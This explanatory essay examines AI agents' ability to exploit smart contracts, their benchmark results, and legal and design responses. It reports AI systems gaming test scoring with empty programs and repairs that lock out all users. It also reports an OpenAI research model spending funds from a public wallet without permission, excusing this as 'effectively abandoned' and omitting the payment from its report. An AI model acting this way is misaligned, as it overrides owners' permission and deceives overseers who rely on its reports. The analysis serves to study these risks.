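The batch auction comes closest to removing the advantage gained from the order of trades, and it also makes cheating easier to detect. Anyone can check afterwards whether all the traders in a batch paid the same price. Only Arbitrum's operator can check whether it followed the order of arrival, and users of an encrypted mempool cannot tell whether the keyholders read transactions early. But a common price works only for trades that can wait and that a single price can settle. The network still needs a rule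 for choosing who goes first when two people want the same name or several bots try to liquidate the same loan.

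## AI agents, and how rules can bind software

People wrote the strategies for all the bots described so far. JaredFromSubway could place a sandwich within seconds, but a programmer had decided in advance what it would buy and what it would check. It lost $7.5 million because the programmer had left out a check.

An AI agent can work out a strategy itself. It combines a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, with tools such as a code editor and a connection to a blockchain. The operator sets a goal, and the agent tries a step, reads the result and picks the next step until it succeeds or runs out of time. The operator can therefore profit from a flaw without knowing it exists. This makes moves the designers did not intend easier to find, and harder to judge by anyone's intent.

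### Agents tested on vulnerable contracts

Researchers usually test this ability without moving real money, on a private copy of a blockchain frozen just before an actual theft. They give the agent the contract that the thief robbed, and count an attempt as a success if the agent ends up with more money than it started with.

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) tested a system called A1 with six language models on 36 smart contracts. At least one model produced a working exploit for 26 of them. The simulated exploits took $9.33 million in total, $8.59 million of it from a single contract. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54 per cent of its runs, at an average cost of $3.59 each. On a standard set of 27 incidents, A1 succeeded on 17, compared with 10 for an older tool that tries many inputs.

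Gervais and Zhou also estimate that an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000, while a defender needs one worth $60,000. The same figures result if examining a contract costs $6 and one contract in 1,000 has a usable flaw, so that each flaw costs $6,000 to find. An attacker takes the flaw's full value, but a defender who receives a 10 per cent reward needs a flaw worth ten times as much to cover that cost.

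The paper's summary overstates the effect of delay because it compares two different measures. It gives the chance of success as 86 to 89 per cent if the agent starts as soon as a flaw appears, and 6 to 21 per cent after a week's delay. But the first range is only the chance that a run finishes in time, while the second is the chance that it finishes in time and finds a working attack. When both conditions are applied to both cases, o3-pro's chance falls from 46.5 to 21.0 per cent.

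Xiao, Killian and colleagues developed a larger test, SCONE-bench, in a research programme with the AI company Anthropic and released it in December 2025. It contains 405 contracts that thieves had exploited since 2020. Ten models, with eight tries at each contract, exploited 207 of them and took a simulated $550.1 million. Some models may have learned about these thefts from published accounts, so the team also reported results for contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. The models exploited 19 of these, or about 56 per cent, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of that sum.

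The same team then ran two models on 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two flaws, worth $3,694 together. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of only about $109 per flaw. On the live network, a copying bot might have taken even that, as one took the $12,000 that Dan Robinson was trying to rescue in 2020. But the flaws were real, and four days after the test a thief used one of them to take about $1,000.

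### Later results, and why they disagree

In February 2026 OpenAI and Paradigm released the benchmark EVMbench, which draws on 117 flaws that human auditors had found. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at exploiting flaws, up from 33.3 per cent for a model released about six months earlier. The best scores at launch were lower for finding flaws (45.6 per cent) and fixing them (41.5 per cent), according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

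Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, object that models may have seen most of these flaws in training. They collected 22 thefts that took place after every model they tested had been released. The best agent identified 65 per cent of the flaws, but none of five agents carried out a profitable attack. Zhou works for BlockSec, which sells security services. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits, has also criticised EVMbench, saying that public audit data contain disputed and invalid findings. Both firms benefit if customers think human auditors are still necessary, though Peng and colleagues published their data and code for others to check.

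Two later tests gave much higher scores. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took an average across 200 cases of 43.7 per cent of what the real thieves had taken, for $2.39 a case. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported since January 2026 in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, but the researchers tested only Anthropic's models.

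| Test | Tasks | Best result | Simulated takings | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, Gervais and Zhou | 36 contracts | 26 exploited, all models combined | $9.33 million | Few thefts later than the models' training data |
| SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues | 405 contracts | 207 exploited, all models combined | $550.1 million | Eight tries, and a million ether or BNB to start with |
| EVMbench, OpenAI | Selected audit findings | 71.0 per cent | – | A clean test chain instead of a copy of the real one |
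| Peng and colleagues | 22 thefts | None exploited | None | No hints, and the agent had to obtain the tokens it needed |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 thefts | 43.7 per cent of real takings | $57.4 million | The agent knew the type of flaw and the function containing it |
| SCONE-bench update, Cheng and colleagues | 12 thefts | All exploited | $35 million | Eight tries |

The test conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. An agent that knows which function is faulty skips the hardest part of the work, and one that starts with a million ether doesn't need to raise money for the attack. The models had also improved between the failures that Peng and colleagues recorded in early March and the results for Mythos Preview in May.

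These tests mostly cover mistakes in a contract's code, like the rounding error at KyberSwap, and reveal little about MEV. EVMbench leaves out anything that depends on precise timing. CyberChainBench consists almost entirely of thefts that fit in one transaction, so it excludes long campaigns such as the one at Compound. An agent that does well on these tests is good at finding errors but may still be poor at competing for a place in a block.

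### Gaming a test

*CyberChainBench* also provides a small example of agents exploiting scoring rules much as trading bots exploit protocols. To reward partial progress, an early version of the scoring gave 0.3 points out of 1 to any attack program that compiled, meaning it was valid code. Agents collected these points by submitting empty programs. An agent that did this in every case would have scored 30 per cent, more than the 20.2 per cent that Gemini 3.1 Pro earned for real attacks under the final rules.

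Something similar happened when agents had to repair a contract. At first, a repair earned full marks if it stopped the original attack. Some agents inserted a line that rejected every caller, which stopped the attack but also locked out all honest users. Huang and colleagues then changed both rules. An attack scored only if it made money, and a repaired contract had to keep accepting real transactions that honest users had made.

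AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A trading bot does the same thing when it exploits a trader's slippage tolerance by buying ahead of her. In both cases, the software accepts a move that the people who wrote the rules did not want. Designers in both fields usually learn about a gap in the rules when somebody uses it, and then write a narrower rule.

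A searcher knows what a slippage tolerance is for and ignores that purpose because doing so is profitable. An AI system, by contrast, may never have been given the purpose of a rule it exploits, in which case it makes little sense to accuse it of bad faith. Developers train such systems partly by scoring their attempts and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score counts programs that compile, training favours them, but the calculation doesn't include the reason for rewarding them.

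Poor performance can also look like gaming. Under the final rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped 98.9 per cent of the attacks, but only 1.1 per cent of the repairs also let honest transactions through. Blocking everybody no longer earned points, so the model probably just failed to write proper repairs.

### The test wallet

Language models, however, are trained on a great deal of text about ownership and permission, and these questions sometimes come up in their reasoning. On 26 June 2026 an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to run its code on Ethereum's Sepolia test network. Transactions there cost test tokens, which have no cash value. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend anyone's tokens. After failing to get free tokens, it checked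 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens, and used them to pay its fees.

A recovery phrase works like a password, so the network accepted the payment as if the owner had made it. The model's log includes a question about whether using the funds was ethical. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model's eventual answer was that the tokens were "effectively abandoned" and worthless. The model's final report to the people who had set the task omitted the payment.

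The harm was trivial, and many developers would not mind someone using tokens from a wallet with a published password. OpenAI was more worried about the model's reasoning, which substituted an estimate of the damage for the owner's permission. The Adelaide man who took $200 from the offline cash machine had made the same mistake of treating a machine's acceptance as proof of permission. The model's case falls between those of the searcher and the empty programs, because the model had evidently learned the idea of permission but gave it too little weight.

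### Making the act impossible

The surest rule is one that the software cannot break. If a DAO bases voting power on token holdings at an earlier block, nobody can take it over with a flash loan, and no one has to find an attacker or prove intent. Operators can restrict AI agents in the same way. Huang and colleagues let their agents reach only a short list of approved internet addresses, so no agent could touch real funds. A wallet contract could likewise let a shopping agent spend up to $100 a day, and only at approved shops.

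*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines in good working order "are embodiments of law". That is true of the wallet contract, which will never release more than its $100 limit. But the contract enforces only the rules that somebody wrote into it. If an approved shop also sells gift cards, the agent can use its allowance to buy cards that it can spend elsewhere.

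Economists call an agreement incomplete if it does not settle what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all agreements are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything and writing down what they do foresee is expensive. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that an AI system's objective is an incomplete contract of this kind. They discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its way, because the reward is its only guide. A human worker would walk around the vase, although no employment contract mentions it. Customs, colleagues and ultimately courts fill in what the contract leaves out, and the worker knows roughly how they would do so.

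A smart contract has the same gaps, and by design nobody decides the cases its code doesn't cover. Mango Markets' code had no rule for a borrower who had raised the price of his own collateral, so the protocol lent him the money. Its designers could have added a cap on positions afterwards, but somebody would then have searched for exploits that the cap didn't prevent. AI agents make that search cheaper. If examining a contract costs about a dollar, as it did in the SCONE-bench scan, even obscure contracts holding a few thousand dollars are worth examining.

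Repairs are harder. Of the 541 robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 were designed to let their owners replace the code. When agents tried to repair these contracts, GPT-5.5 stopped the attack without breaking anything else in 23.4 per cent of cases.

### Attaching a penalty

Designers can leave an act possible but make it expensive by penalising it automatically. Such a penalty needs no trial or proof of intent, and it works even against anonymous operators if they have deposited money beforehand. It also suits profit-seeking software, which can include a penalty in its calculations but may not be able to include a moral objection.

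The size of the number is the difficulty. Let G be the gain from a forbidden act, F the penalty and p the probability that the system detects the act. If the offender keeps the gain either way, the penalty deters him only when

p × F > G.

In April 2023 detection was practically certain, but the penalty was about $1,800 and the gain was $25 million. If a network catches only half of all offences, the penalty must be twice the gain to deter them.

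*TxBench* (2026) gave four general-purpose AI models the records of 193 transactions, 91 of them attacks, with names and addresses removed. The best model caught 51 per cent of the attacks that exploited a contract. None caught any of the 14 thefts with stolen keys, because such a theft usually looks like an ordinary transfer. The models had no special training for the task, and purpose-built detectors may well do better. At a detection rate of 51 per cent, though, deterring a $25 million theft would take a penalty of about $49 million, and every participant, honest or not, would have to deposit that much.

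A penalty can also change what people think they are allowed to do. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded several day-care centres in Haifa to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents began to treat the fine as the price of extra care. The lawyers for the Peraire-Bueno brothers similarly argued that slashing was a disincentive and not a rule, and they won. An operator who tells an agent to maximise profit after all costs has set it up from the start to treat penalties as costs rather than prohibitions.

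### Judging the operator afterwards

A law against fraud sets a general standard rather than listing every kind of fraud, and courts decide later whether a particular scheme violates it. This is how American law could apply to trades on Mango Markets that nobody had described when Congress wrote the statutes. A general standard can also fill the gaps in an incomplete smart contract.

This flexibility creates uncertainty, and the DeFi Education Fund objected to the honest-validator theory on the same ground. Courts also have to find the operator, who is often anonymous.

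AI agents complicate wire fraud and manipulation cases, which generally depend on intent. Suppose a man gives an agent $5 million and tells it to earn as much as it can on lending platforms. While he sleeps, the agent takes both sides of a bet, drives up the price of a thinly traded token and borrows $100 million. Eisenberg planned those steps himself, but this man could not have explained them.

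If he had told the agent to manipulate the price, the case would be easy, because the agent would be his tool. The case is also manageable if he suspected the agent would do this and deliberately avoided finding out. The US Supreme Court held in 2011, in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, that a person counts as knowing a fact if he believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. The case is hard if he honestly believed the agent would not manipulate the price. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that courts cannot straightforwardly apply ideas such as intent to the AI system itself, so there may be no guilty mind in either the person or the agent.

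Prosecutors lost their cases against the Peraire-Bueno brothers and Eisenberg, who had planned carefully but in whose conduct the judges could find no false statement. An AI agent seeking votes for a proposal might write, as the Tornado Cash attacker did, that the new code matches an earlier version when it doesn't. The false statement would be public, but prosecutors would have to find a person who meant it.

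Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017 a fault on the exchange Quoine cut it off from outside prices, and a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether there at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, but the court decided for B2C2. To determine whether B2C2 had known that the other side was making a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer had known, since the program did only what he had written. He had put in a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case market data failed, and had not planned to exploit anyone's error. The same method works for the bots in the earlier cases, but not for an agent whose developer wrote none of its strategy.

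### Liability without intent

Lawmakers could make operators strictly liable for the harm their agents do, whatever they intended and however careful they were, just as the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does if it escapes. Operators would then have a reason to test their agents properly and to leave switched off any they can't control, and they would have no incentive to stay ignorant of what their agents might do.

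But a strict liability law still has to say which harms count. An agent that wins an arbitrage takes the profit from a slower rival, and an agent that liquidates a loan costs the borrower a fee, but nobody thinks the operator should compensate them. The victim of a sandwich attack has a better claim. To distinguish these cases, a court must decide which trades are wrongful, the question strict liability seemed to avoid. The man in the example may also be unable to repay $100 million if the agent has since lost it.

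The European Union has extended strict liability to software through its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data that a defective product causes. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would do little to help somebody whose money an agent had taken on an exchange.

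Negligence is a milder rule, under which the operator pays only if he took too little care in deploying the agent. American judges sometimes express this as a comparison. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

If a position limit would have cost an operator $1,000 in lost trades and removed a 1 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss to others, the operator should have used it, because the expected loss of $5,000 exceeds the cost. The tests described above affect the probability used in this calculation. After 2025, it is difficult for an operator to argue that nobody could have expected an agent with tools and a profit target to find and exploit a flaw.

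Regulators already punish firms for careless automation without proving bad intent. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital switched on faulty trading software, which lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined it $12 million the next year for having inadequate controls. As a registered firm, Knight had a duty to have such controls, but a private person running an agent from home has no comparable duty.

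A duty to monitor would extend the operator's obligation beyond deployment. European rules for algorithmic trading on conventional markets require firms to watch their programs in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and to be able to cancel all orders at once. On a blockchain, such an alert would come too late if the whole theft fits into one transaction, so an operator would have to check trades before sending them. The operator also could not rely on the agent's own account of its actions. OpenAI discovered the payments from the test wallet on 25 September, 91 days after they happened, when it audited old runs. It has since expanded its monitoring to cover all of its models' activity.

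Under a California law in force since January 2026, a person who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The man who was asleep could not use that defence there. The plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the case, including that the operator had breached a duty where the claim requires one. The law does not apply to criminal charges. Judge Clarke's ruling of November 2026 does not address harm that an AI system causes autonomously, because the brothers had designed their attack themselves.

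### Agents that refuse

In a 2025 article, *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed instead that developers build agents that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the person giving the orders. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the argument, the law of agency developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. An accountant whose employer tells her to forge an invoice is supposed to refuse, and she can go to prison if she doesn't. This protects outsiders from the employer. If he replaces her with software that does whatever he asks, the protection disappears, and he can also say that he never knew the details.

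A law-following agent would be useful where the other methods fail. It would stop before causing harm, so compliance would not depend on finding the operator later, and it could apply a general standard to an exploit that no designer foresaw. The agent in the example would consider a purchase to inflate the value of its own collateral, recognise this as manipulation and look for another way to earn money.

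A rule to obey the law would have helped less in April 2023, because it was unclear whether the attack through MEV-Boost was illegal. An agent that refused whenever the law was doubtful would have turned down the attack, but it would also turn down much ordinary business, because regulators have yet to decide what MEV is. If it had instead gone ahead whenever it had a respectable legal argument, it would have carried out the attack, since its argument would have been good enough to win.

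Developers could instead design agents to follow the purpose of rules. An agent that had read the documentation for MEV-Boost could have inferred that validators were not supposed to see a block's contents and then replace the block. Purposes are much harder to identify in a case like Compound, where the people who had bought the votes and the people who lost disagreed about what voting was for. An agent that respected every stated purpose would also be easy to cheat, because anyone can publish a token with a note saying that buyers are not meant to sell it.

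The law may also be a poor guide for agents even where it is clear. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that some acts that are harmless when people do them become harmful when software does them quickly and in great numbers. It adds that many capable agents together could learn to get around controls meant for human manipulators. The market could then become easier to rig even if each agent stayed within the law.

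The most practical objection is that operators choose their agents. Huang and colleagues ran their main tests with safety filters switched off wherever the developers allowed it, to measure what the models could do. A thief would also want the filters off, and he does not need a developer's consent if he can download a model and retrain it. DeepSeek V4, from a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to use, scored 36.6 per cent in the researchers' exploit test, not far behind GPT-5.5, and cost 37 cents a case. Refusal built into commercial agents would restrain a bank, a broker or a careless customer who never wanted to break the law, but the people behind the attacks in the earlier cases would have picked a different model.
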